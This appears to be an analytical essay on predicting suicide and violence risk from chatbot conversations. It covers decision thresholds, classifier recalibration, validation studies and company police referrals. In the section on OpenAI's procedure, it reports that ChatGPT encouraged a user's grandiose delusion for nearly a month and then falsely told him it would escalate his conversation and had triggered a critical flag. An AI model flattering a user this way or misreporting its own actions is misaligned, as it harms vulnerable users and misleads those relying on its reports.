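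Refusing to assign a weight to a miss amounts to giving it infinite weight, which lowers the threshold for a police visit to zero. A very large finite weight has the same effect. At 10,000,000 units, the threshold is 0.0005%, which is below the 0.002% chance that a user who has disclosed nothing to the machine is in danger, so police should visit all one million users. Nobody proposes this. Any company that does not send police to every user has implicitly given a miss a finite weight.

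Needless police visits can also do lasting harm. If missing a real case is extremely bad, that is a reason to act early with responses that rarely hurt anyone, rather than to use the most forceful response on weak evidence.

Studies with realistic costs reach a similar conclusion. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, by Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, modelled two ways of helping American patients whom a risk model had flagged. Safety planning with follow-up telephone calls reduced suicide attempts by 17% and cost $96 a year per patient. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, reduced them by 53% and cost $1,088.

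The calls were cost-effective if at least 0.8% of the selected patients would otherwise attempt suicide, and the therapy if at least 1.7% would. These thresholds are low because suicide is so harmful. Ross and colleagues compare them with American guidelines that recommend blood thinners for patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%. So the formula can account for the gravity of a death without treating it as infinite.

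The thresholds barely changed when Ross and colleagues halved or doubled the population's suicide risk. They depended much more on how well the help worked, and the threshold for calls rose to 1.6% when the calls prevented half as many attempts. Most of the evidence that these interventions work comes from people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. A stranger's call to someone who had only typed to a chatbot might do less good.

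The objection does show that the result depends heavily on how a miss is weighed against a needless visit. In the invented example, visiting everyone who disclosed to the machine becomes worthwhile once a miss is given a weight of more than 1,875 units, equal to 37.5 needless visits instead of the 20 assumed. Reasonable people could disagree by that much. Wynants and colleagues recommend testing a model at a range of thresholds. A very cautious person might set the threshold for ovarian surgery at 1% instead of 6%. If a company's decision changes within such a range, it depends on the company's values as much as on its data, and the company should be able to defend those values.

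### Correcting a classifier for a new setting

All of these decisions require a trustworthy probability, but a classifier's probability may come from a setting with a very different base rate. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that developers often deliberately train medical models on data with a more even balance of cases and non-cases than is found among real patients.

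Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the standard correction in 2002. In the form of odds it is

corrected odds = stated odds × (new base odds ÷ old base odds)

Suppose a classifier is trained on data in which half the conversations contain an indicator, and it gives a user's conversation a 90% probability of containing one. The stated odds are 9 to 1, and the old base odds are 1 to 1. If the new base odds are 1 to 666, the corrected odds are 9 to 666, a probability of about 1.3%. The classifier may need this correction even if it was perfectly calibrated on its training data.

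Saerens and colleagues also offered a method for when the new base rate is unknown. It starts from the old rate, corrects every score, and takes the average of the corrected scores as its new estimate of the base rate. It then repeats the correction with each new estimate until the estimate settles. The method needs no human labels for the new data. On medical records of diabetes, it raised the share of correct classifications from 67.4% to 76.3%, close to the 78.3% they achieved with the true base rate.

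The method is still among the best available, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), but it is guaranteed to find the true base rate only if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. It may also do poorly when the base rate is very low. The lowest rate Saerens and colleagues tested was 10%, which the method estimated as 14.7%. An error that large would obscure a rate like 0.15%.

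A more basic difficulty is that the correction assumes label shift, in which the number of people in each group changes but the people in each group look the same as before. A flu epidemic is roughly like this, because more people have flu but their symptoms are the usual ones. Greater candour instead changes what people in each group say, while the size of each group stays the same. In the invented example, 100 people are in danger in both settings, but people in danger and people out of danger both say more to the machine.

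The correction fails badly in this example. The base rate of danger is the same in both settings, so the formula leaves the 9.1% from the human setting unchanged, when the true figure for the machine is 2.6%. The method for unknown base rates does even worse, because it attributes the increase from 330 disclosures to 3,080 entirely to more people being in danger. It would estimate that about 9,300 people are in danger, when the true number is 100, and that a discloser has a 90% chance of being one of them.

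*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes a similar problem in medicine. When clinics change what they record about patients and when they record it, a model trained on the old records can make wrong predictions from the new ones, even if the patients are just as ill as before. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) adds that several kinds of change usually happen together in healthcare, so methods designed for only one of them fail.

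Knowing the true base rate of danger would not be enough to correct the probabilities. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, studied the same problem in bank lending, where a lender may have a good estimate of how many borrowers will default but not of which ones. Many sets of corrected probabilities add up to the same total, and the choice between them depends on what kind of change the lender assumes has occurred.

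A known base rate can still limit the share of disclosers who could be in danger. If only 100 people in the million are in danger and 3,080 disclose, at most 3.2% of the disclosers can be in danger, even if every person in danger is among them. That is below the 4.8% threshold, so the company could reject a policy of visiting every discloser without learning who was in danger. With 680 disclosers the limit is 14.7%, which is above the threshold, so the company could not decide from the base rate alone.

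More text from users would not solve the problem either. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that unlabelled data from a new setting cannot reveal a classifier's accuracy there without assumptions about what has changed, because the same messages are compatible with different error rates. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) says that adapting to concept shift, in which the same evidence comes to imply something different, is impossible without labelled data from the new setting.

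Labels for chatbot messages would have to be based on outcomes, because a clinician who labels messages by how alarming they sound repeats the old assumption about what the words mean. Outcome data are hard to get. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) identifies the scarcity of labels as a fundamental obstacle to checking medical AI after its release, and suggests sampling that covers the important subgroups.

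Disclosers are the obvious subgroup to study first. If 2.6% of them were in danger, following up a random 1,000 would give a margin of error of about one percentage point, small enough to distinguish 2.6% from the 4.8% threshold or the 9.1% in the human setting. Researchers would also have to record what help people received and account for its effect.

Flores and colleagues' work suggests that a probability needs to be accurate only near the thresholds where it would change a decision. It hardly matters whether a user's true risk is 30% or 40% if either would lead to a visit.

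The people who stay silent are much harder to study. In the example, 20 of the nearly 997,000 silent people are in danger, so a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include none of them. To learn how much a person's silence should lower concern, researchers would need to link chat accounts to hospital and death records for a very large number of users, most of whom have never mentioned suicide.

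## Validation studies: how well statements and classifiers identify people in danger

Researchers can check a classifier's flags against experts' labels of the same text, to see how well it finds indicators of risk, or against what later happened to the people who wrote it, to see how well it predicts outcomes. A classifier could match the experts perfectly and still be poor at predicting who will attempt suicide, because the experts may be poor at it too.

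Nearly all tests on chatbot conversations use expert labels rather than users' later outcomes. Labelling takes days or weeks, whereas outcomes take months or years and are so rare that a study needs thousands of people to observe many of them. Many of these tests also use text from simulated users, who have no later outcomes. Removing real users' names protects their privacy but also stops researchers from finding them in hospital records. The evidence on outcomes therefore comes from suicide research, which has followed people for decades.

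### What happened to people later

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research, with 3,428 estimates of how well individual risk factors predicted later suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. No category of risk factor did much better than chance, and prediction had not improved over time. But the average study lasted nearly ten years, whereas triage concerns risk over hours and days. The studies also rarely combined risk factors the way prediction models do.

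*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models from five countries, covering more than 14 million people, according to HCPLive's *Suicide prediction models show significant inaccuracy*. Most models had an overall accuracy of at least 80%, but in most, no more than one positive prediction in 100 was correct, according to a summary in *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*. Because few people die by suicide, a model can have high overall accuracy even when nearly all its positive predictions are wrong.

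Models built on health records can identify a small group of patients at higher risk. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores preceded 43% of suicide attempts and 48% of suicide deaths. Within 90 days, 5.4% of those high-scoring patients attempted suicide and 0.26% died by suicide. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* compared several methods on similar records and found that more elaborate modelling added little.

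Suicide is harder to predict over shorter periods, and a chatbot company deciding whether to call someone tonight has to predict over less than a day. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* applied a transformer, the type of model behind chatbots, to veterans' records. Among the 5% with the highest predicted risk, 1.6% died by suicide within 180 days of leaving hospital, but only 0.19% within a week.

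A person's own statement is a simpler predictor than any of these models. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. These statements had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 86% for later suicide. In the studies that followed people over time, for an average of about nine years, 1.7% of those who had expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide. Suicide plans were a stronger predictor than thoughts, but only four studies measured them.

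The results depended heavily on where the people came from:

| | Psychiatric patients | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 46% | 22% |
| Specificity | 81% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 3.9% | 0.3% |

Outside psychiatry, the statement missed a larger share of the people who died, although McHugh and colleagues had expected it to work better there because people have fewer other problems. How many participants expressed suicidal thoughts was associated with 58% of the variation in sensitivity between studies. When more people disclose such thoughts, they include more of those who will die and more of those who won't, and greater candour with chatbots would create the same trade-off. However, these studies can't separate the effect of candour from that of illness, because psychiatric patients also have more such thoughts to report.

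A rough calculation from the pooled figures suggests that a statement of suicidal thoughts multiplied the odds of suicide by about 5.5 outside psychiatry and 2.4 within it. Such statements were more informative where fewer people made them, although the margins of error are wide. In emergency psychiatry, an extreme case, *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) found suicidal thoughts in 76.4% of presentations. Thoughts that common can't do much to identify the few patients who will die, and the study found only a very weak association with later suicide.

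### People who said no

Many people who die by suicide have told a clinician that they were not thinking about it. *Predicting short-term suicide risk* cites several studies in which most of the patients who died had denied suicidal ideas at their final interview. Medical notes often don't mention suicidality either. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* found that Swedish hospital and specialist records mentioned suicidal thoughts or behaviour for only 24% of people treated for physical conditions in the two years before their suicide. Many of the others had probably never been asked.

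The largest of these studies, *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide*, covered 391,492 patients of the American veterans' health service. All had completed a depression questionnaire that asks how often they have recently thought of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Of the 310 who died by suicide during the study, 222 (71.6%) had answered "not at all" to that question on their most recent form.

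This is weaker evidence against the questionnaire than it seems, because about 88% of all the patients gave that answer. Those patients' yearly suicide rate was 44 per 100,000, compared with 176 among those who answered "nearly every day". Only 19 of the 222 died within 30 days of filling in the form, so many of the others may have answered truthfully and become suicidal later.

Some veterans have told researchers that they denied having suicidal thoughts out of shame, because the thoughts felt too private to share with strangers, or because they worried about the consequences. People give similar reasons for confiding in chatbots, so some of the patients a clinic's form misses might disclose their thoughts to one. Patients whose suicidal thoughts had not yet begun would have none to disclose.

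### Answers typed into a screen

The best comparison of private answers with clinicians' judgement comes from a study in a Boston emergency department. Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, enrolled 1,818 patients who arrived in psychiatric distress. Each patient spent about 25 minutes on a tablet, answering questions about suicidal thoughts, trauma and treatment and taking two reaction-time tests. Separately, the treating clinician estimated how likely the patient was to attempt suicide. Follow-up surveys and medical records showed that about 13% of patients made an attempt within one month and 22% within six.

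Nock and colleagues compared the methods by the chance that each would rank a patient who attempted suicide above one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5. For attempts within six months, the tablet scored 0.77 and the clinicians 0.60. The one-month scores were closer, at 0.76 and 0.67, and their margins of error overlapped.

Candour is only one possible reason for the tablet's advantage over the clinicians. The tablet model weighted dozens of answers using a statistical rule, while the clinicians filled in a brief survey. The survey also asked them what would happen without treatment, though many patients presumably were treated.

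When the researchers combined 20 of the tablet answers with a score from health records, the model's high-risk group contained 29% of patients and 65% of those who attempted suicide within a month. Nearly a third of the high-risk group made an attempt, far more than the one in 100 typical of earlier models. But a high proportion was much easier to reach in this sample, because about one in eight of all the patients attempted suicide within a month.

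Questionnaires also help predict suicide attempts among people at lower risk. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* linked answers from 130,028 young outpatients to health records, which showed that 549 of them attempted suicide within a year. Adding four questions to the standard nine improved the predictions.

Greist, Mundt and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive Value of Baseline Electronic Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale (eC-SSRS) Assessments*, studied a suicide interview that a computer had given to 8,837 participants in clinical trials. The more severe the suicidal thoughts people reported at the start, the more likely they were to report suicidal behaviour later, and intent to act was the best predictor.

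However, participants reported both the thoughts and the behaviour to the same program. More candid participants would report more of both, which could produce an association even if the thoughts did not predict the behaviour. Several of the researchers also had a financial interest in the program. Even when participants reported to a computer, the absence of stated intent did not rule out danger. Among the 2,077 participants in trials unrelated to psychiatry, nobody reported intent to act during follow-up, yet 11 reported suicidal behaviour.

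### Tests on messages and conversations

Tests of chatbot classifiers, which only have to recognise a worrying message, report much higher accuracy than these outcome studies.

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) tested a filter from the health technology company Verily on 1,800 messages. Two other guardrails did much worse at detecting self-harm. One caught 70% of the self-harm messages and wrongly flagged 17% of the others, while the second caught 84% but wrongly flagged almost half of the others.

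Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a two-stage system from their employer, Sword Health, on prompts, Reddit posts and simulated conversations. A small classifier reads each message along with the earlier conversation, and a reasoning model then checks the flagged messages to rule out hyperbole, metaphor and memories of past crises. Five psychologists labelled the conversations, and a message counted as risky if any one of them flagged it.

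Real conversations are much rarer in this research. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) sampled 20,000 conversations from users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, who had agreed to share data for research. Most of the team worked for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. A language model labelled every conversation, and clinicians who couldn't see its labels reviewed a random sample of 600.

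| Test | Text | Target | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* | 1,800 messages | Suicide | 94% | 99% |
| Areias and colleagues | Single prompts written by people | Self-harm | 88% | 98% |
| Areias and colleagues | Reddit posts | Self-harm | 88% | 94% |
| Areias and colleagues | Simulated conversations | Self-harm | 91% | 100% |
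| Areias and colleagues | Simulated conversations | Harm to others | 92% | 93% |
| Stamatis and colleagues | 600 real conversations | Suicide or self-harm | 100% | 99% |

The 100% sensitivity in the last row is based on six conversations, and the true figure could be as low as 54%. The model also flagged five conversations that the clinicians considered safe, so its positive predictive value was 55%.

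This model was used for the audit, while a separate live classifier protected users at the time. Across the 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the live classifier had missed. The live classifier had caught another 456 of the conversations that the auditing model flagged. If all 456 were real cases, it found 85% of the cases that the audit identified, and if some were not, it found a smaller share. The chatbot itself gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed conversations.

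Studies of risk detection have so far tested only moderately long conversations. Areias and colleagues found no loss of accuracy as conversations grew, but their longest category was 19 turns or more. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* capped its simulated chats at 20 turns or 4,000 words to standardise the time clinicians spent on them. By comparison, Sophie Rottenberg's log ran to almost 1,800 pages. OpenAI estimated that its models stayed more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, but that estimate covers the chatbot's replies, not the accuracy of a classifier, which could be higher or lower.

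Classifiers are known to struggle with indirect language. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not respond, though the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered help. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) tested indirect language systematically, but its examples came from a language model instructed to hint at wanting to disappear. Such hints may be easier for models to recognise than a code one person invented.

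*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 chatbot versions with 200 simulated patients, whose risks could emerge gradually. On average the chatbots scored 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but only 79.9 for exploring risk, which includes asking for details that would show how serious a vague remark is. The team checked the realism of the simulated patients against 50 real conversations, but these came from studies that had excluded users at risk, so the check can't show whether the simulated suicidal patients talk like real ones.

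The headline results of these tests aren't broken down by fiction, dialect or language. Areias and colleagues gave 40% of their simulated users minority racial backgrounds, but a language model wrote what those users said, so their speech may not have varied as much as their profiles. The stage that checks for hyperbole might help with fiction, but a suicidal character in a novel can speak literally.

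The evidence on violence is weaker still. Areias and colleagues created test cases of people who intended to harm others by rewriting real narratives from the perspective of the person making the threat. Somebody who is planning an attack may be much more guarded. None of these tests included follow-up to see whether violence occurred.

### How far clinicians agree

A classifier's measured accuracy is only as trustworthy as the labels it is tested against. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a chatbot's reply was desirable. If the labels are yes-or-no and all clinicians make mistakes equally often and independently, that rate of agreement would mean each is right 82% to 87% of the time. A flawless classifier tested against one clinician's labels would then score only 82% to 87%, and one that scored 95% would have to be reproducing some of the clinician's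 mistakes.

Combining clinicians' opinions improves accuracy. Under the same assumptions, if two clinicians agree 74% of the time, a majority vote of three would be right about 94% of the time. But voting reduces only the mistakes that clinicians make independently, not those caused by assumptions they share from treating clinic patients.

How often raters agree on risk level depends on what they are rating. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians gave the same severity rating 65.7% of the time for suicide risk and 83.9% of the time for self-harm. These figures include transcripts with no such risk, which are presumably easier to agree on. The automated judge matched the clinicians' consensus on suicide severity 77.5% of the time. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters put 81 of 94 items in the same category, and their severity ratings were within one level of each other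 on 89. A one-level difference can still matter, because it may determine whether someone is shown a helpline banner or their family is called.

Clinicians also disagree about timing. The psychologists in Areias and colleagues' study agreed well on which conversations contained risk but less well on which messages did. When they disagreed about where the risk first appeared, they were about two turns apart on average. So clinicians agree more about whether risk is present than about how serious it is or when it began.

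### Moving a tool into private chats

A model built on clinic records usually can't run on a chatbot without major changes, because it relies on diagnoses, prescriptions and past hospital visits. In Nock and colleagues' study, the health-record score was among the most important predictors, along with patients' answers about suicidal thoughts. A chatbot company has only the text of its conversations, and users may not mention their medical history.

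Crisis-line messages are closer in form, but nearly everyone who writes to a crisis line is in distress or worried about somebody who is. A classifier trained on these messages would learn to separate urgent cases from less urgent ones. Its training data would contain few examples of song lyrics, history homework or people saying a meeting made them want to die, so it would probably raise too many alarms on a general chatbot.

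People on Reddit also usually tell their whole story at once, to strangers who know nothing about it, while a chatbot user may reveal it in fragments over several days. Areias and colleagues' system had an overall specificity of 94% on Reddit posts and 85% on simulated conversations based on such posts, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the conversations added violence as a category. Specificity for self-harm in the conversations was 100%, so almost all the false alarms must have been about violence. For self-harm alone, the system did at least as well on conversations as on posts.

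A tool's predictive value also depends on the base rate where it is used. In a test where about 7% of messages were about suicide, 87.5% of the suicide flags from Verily's filter were correct. OpenAI estimates the rate among ChatGPT messages at 0.05%. At that rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 4% of the filter's flags would be correct.

Training on the right kind of text is only a partial remedy. Slingshot AI trained Ash's live classifier on real usage, and it still missed the 80 conversations. Such training also can't determine how much danger a correctly identified statement indicates. Among people who expressed suicidal thoughts in McHugh and colleagues' data, psychiatric patients were 13 times as likely to die by suicide as people from other settings. A general chatbot has users from both groups and often can't tell them apart.

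### A study that could settle calibration

To test how well statements to a chatbot predict suicide attempts, researchers could invite a random sample of adult users, including many who had never mentioned suicide, and ask for permission to link their chats to hospital and death records. They would randomly assign participants to answer the same questions about suicide from either the chatbot or a clinician. They would then group participants by what they had said and to whom, and compare each group's predicted risk with the share who attempted suicide.

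This design would show whether the same words indicate a different level of risk when people say them to a machine. Researchers would also need to record what help each person received, because a clinician who hears about a plan will act on it.

The study would have to be large. About 0.4% of the young outpatients who completed the questionnaire attempted suicide within a year. At that rate, it would need about 24,000 people to observe 100 attempts. Deaths are too rare to be the main outcome, since the veterans' study recorded only 310 among nearly 400,000 patients.

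Nock and colleagues showed that many people will consent to research even in a crisis, enrolling 79% of the 2,532 patients they approached. But another 193 were too impaired by psychiatric symptoms to take part, 132 declined, and only 61% of the final sample completed the one-month survey. The researchers adjusted for the missing answers statistically, which works only if the people who didn't respond resemble those who did in the ways that matter. Medical records would fill some of the gaps but would miss suicide attempts that never led to treatment.

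Asking for consent could also change what people type. A user who knows that researchers will link a chat to hospital records may be no more candid with the chatbot than with a doctor, in which case the study would miss the candour it set out to examine. Researchers could instead ask permission to use chats that people had already written, which would leave the conversations unaffected. But people who had died could not consent, and those with the most to hide might refuse.

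Linking the data is itself dangerous because a file that joins someone's most private conversations to their medical history would do great harm if it leaked. An ethics board exempted Stamatis and colleagues' audit from full review because the researchers recorded the data without identifying anyone, but a follow-up study could not use that exemption.

Researchers who read messages as they arrive would have to respond to emergencies. They could not withhold help to test a prediction, so the study could only measure risk among people who were getting some help. Waiting months to read the chats would affect outcomes less, but the researchers might discover that a participant had described a plan while nobody was reading. An ethics committee would have to decide whether the chatbot's ordinary safeguards were enough protection in the meantime.

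## Cases in which companies reviewed or reported what users wrote

Companies already have to decide which users to ban and which to report to the police, although no study has linked what people tell a chatbot to what they later do. OpenAI has described its procedure in some detail, and most of the well-known cases involve ChatGPT.

### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI uses automated systems to detect signs of danger in what users write and how they behave on the service. These systems include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. Under the procedure OpenAI published in April 2026, the employees who review flags also look for patterns over time and decide whether the user has broken the rules and whether the user may commit violence.

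When a user breaks OpenAI's rules but isn't dangerous, the company usually bans them without telling anyone else. It may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, and the user can appeal. Cases that show signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI tells the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

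Who OpenAI notifies depends on who is in danger. When a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents, but it shares only the information they need to keep the child safe. Adults can name a trusted contact. The April procedure, like the earlier one, mentions the police only in cases of danger to other people.

OpenAI added a milder step in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, parents with linked accounts have also received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Ending a chat is much less severe than a police visit, but it could still harm someone who is frightened by their own violent thoughts and has told nobody else,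 because they would lose the one place where they had brought them up.

The procedure doesn't always work as described. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found this failure. Users also can't rely on the chatbot to tell them whether anyone is reading their conversations. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts of Allan Brooks. ChatGPT had spent nearly a month encouraging his belief that the world's fate was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked to report it, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation for review inside OpenAI. It also told him that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag.

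Anthropic's protocol for Claude covers only suicide and self-harm, so it doesn't settle when the company would tell the police about a threat to someone else. Reports from September 2026 described a referral concerning a woman in Florida who had used Claude like a diary. That description doesn't establish that she meant harm. People write in diaries to relieve feelings as well as to make plans, and they don't expect someone else to read the entries and judge which they were doing.

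### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for violating its usage policy but did not refer the case to the police. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the company made this decision because it found no "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time.

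The attack took place in February 2026. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and passed that account to the police. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes Altman as being "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", and criticises OpenAI for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge when it published a description of its safety procedure a few days later.

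By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had made its criteria for referral more flexible. A user can now meet the criteria without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, as long as there may be a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today.

At least part of the change seems to have come before the attack, though it looks like a response to it. The letter was written in the same month as the shooting, and O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months" before the letter. If so, OpenAI could have used the looser criteria to recheck accounts it had banned under the stricter ones. That would have been far less work than screening every user again, and somebody had already judged those accounts to be worth closing. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review.

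The case also shows a weakness of bans. Banned users learn that the company has noticed them, and the company can no longer see what they write on that account. A ban may well stop someone from using the chatbot to plan an attack. But if the person carries on under another account, the company has lost the history that would make the new messages worrying.

Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had about eight months to act. Their legal options would have depended on what they found, and a person who has not threatened anyone in particular may not have committed a crime.

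Other accusations against OpenAI are less well established. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces New Scrutiny Over Missed Police Alerts*, a digest of other outlets' coverage, mentions internal warnings in which staff urged the company to notify police about violent conversations, which its leaders did not always do. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI after two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. According to Condon's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026), OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged both suspects to seek real-world support and that it had cooperated with the police in both cases. Neither report establishes what OpenAI's reviewers knew before the shootings, or whether they had seen the conversations.

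### A man held for 54 days

When OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, it linked to two news stories as evidence. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, and the other was about a man in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom the authorities accuse of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the Brazilian story, in which OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

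His lawyer denies his guilt. The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, the referral led to an innocent man being detained for almost two months and losing all contact with his son. The length of his detention isn't evidence either way, since people accused of planning to kill a child may be held for weeks whether or not they meant to do it.

The lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, investigators could misread his messages. The meaning of "yes, tonight" depends on what the chatbot had just asked, and a violent passage reads differently if the chatbot proposed the story it belongs to. OpenAI's own reviewers are supposed to assess messages in context, and an investigator who receives them later, in another country and language, needs that context even more.

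### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 15 a week, or one during the quarter for every six million weekly users. OpenAI's estimates of how often users show signs of suicidal intent or psychosis did not include one for violence, so there is no baseline for judging whether the number of referrals is as low as it sounds.

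Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the announcement also lacks a figure for any earlier quarter and a breakdown by country or result. The announcement also omits the number of accounts banned or paused. Very different systems could produce the same 200 referrals, and telling them apart requires the number of conversations that staff reviewed and some idea of what happened afterwards. All the numbers in this table are invented except the 200.

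| | Few misses | Many misses | Many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users whose conversations staff reviewed | 2,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Referred to police | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Referred and dangerous | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Dangerous but not referred | 10 | 400 | 5 |
| Share of referrals that were right | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Share of dangerous users referred | 91% | 20% | 80% |

A rise from 200 to 400 next quarter would be just as hard to interpret. More users might be dangerous, more users might be candid, or OpenAI might have become more willing to call the police.

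The Brazilian case doesn't help explain the 200, because OpenAI must have made that referral before the third quarter began. Counting back 54 days from 13 August puts the arrest around 20 June.

OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation material between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of police referrals. American law requires companies to report such material when they know about it. The two kinds of report also involve different judgements, because possessing an illegal image is itself an offence, whereas a referral about violence usually depends on a guess about what someone will do next.

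OpenAI plans to publish the first of its six-monthly Community Safety Reports in early 2027. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. OpenAI has disclosed more about organised misuse. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes case studies of individual operations, including a crime network reportedly based in Cambodia, and a running total of more than 40 networks. OpenAI could describe referrals about individuals in a similar way, but it would have to remove much more detail to keep people from recognising themselves or their neighbours.

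### The people who read the flags

Reviewers need time to read if they are to make careful decisions. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. One woman, whom the story calls Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

Some invented numbers show why a small team would struggle. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, and its classifier for violence wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them each week (a specificity of 99.9%). That makes 1.2 million false flags. If each takes five minutes to read, reviewing them takes 100,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 2,500 people. A classifier that produced a tenth as many false flags would still require 250 reviewers, not counting the staff needed to handle real threats.

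A small team can therefore cope only if software first filters out nearly all conversations. The software's threshold, rather than the reviewers' judgement, then determines what happens to most users. Lowering it would send reviewers more of the dangerous conversations but also lengthen the queue, and a correct decision next week would be too late for someone who intends to act tonight.

### Whether to refer more people

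Supporters of a lower threshold can point out that a company that dismisses a user's message may be dismissing the only warning anyone will get. Sophie Rottenberg confided only in ChatGPT about suicide, and a person who is thinking of violence may be just as secretive. By contrast, when a patient says something alarming to a doctor, the patient's family may also have noticed something.

The police may also know things that the company doesn't. Suppose a conversation suggests a 1% chance that the user will attack someone, and the police have a type of record on the user that is 20 times as common among attackers as among other flagged users. If the two clues are otherwise unrelated, the odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. Neither the company nor the police could reach that figure alone. This seems to me the best argument for referring people to the police on weaker evidence,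 especially users who never name a target.

However, it depends on the police checking their records first. A company can choose whether to make a referral, but it can't control what happens next. Officers who hear that a man has talked about killing people may arrive armed and expecting violence, and a confused or frightened person may react badly. In another country, the report may reach a police force that jails people for much less. If the police find nothing on somebody, they should be less concerned, but they may feel unable to drop the matter once they have the company's warning in writing.

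More referrals could also make users as guarded with AI systems as many patients are with clinicians. People with serious plans may be especially likely to stop talking, because they have more to lose from a referral than people with passing thoughts. The remaining warning signs could then come increasingly from harmless people. The company would be making more referrals, but each would be weaker evidence of a real threat.

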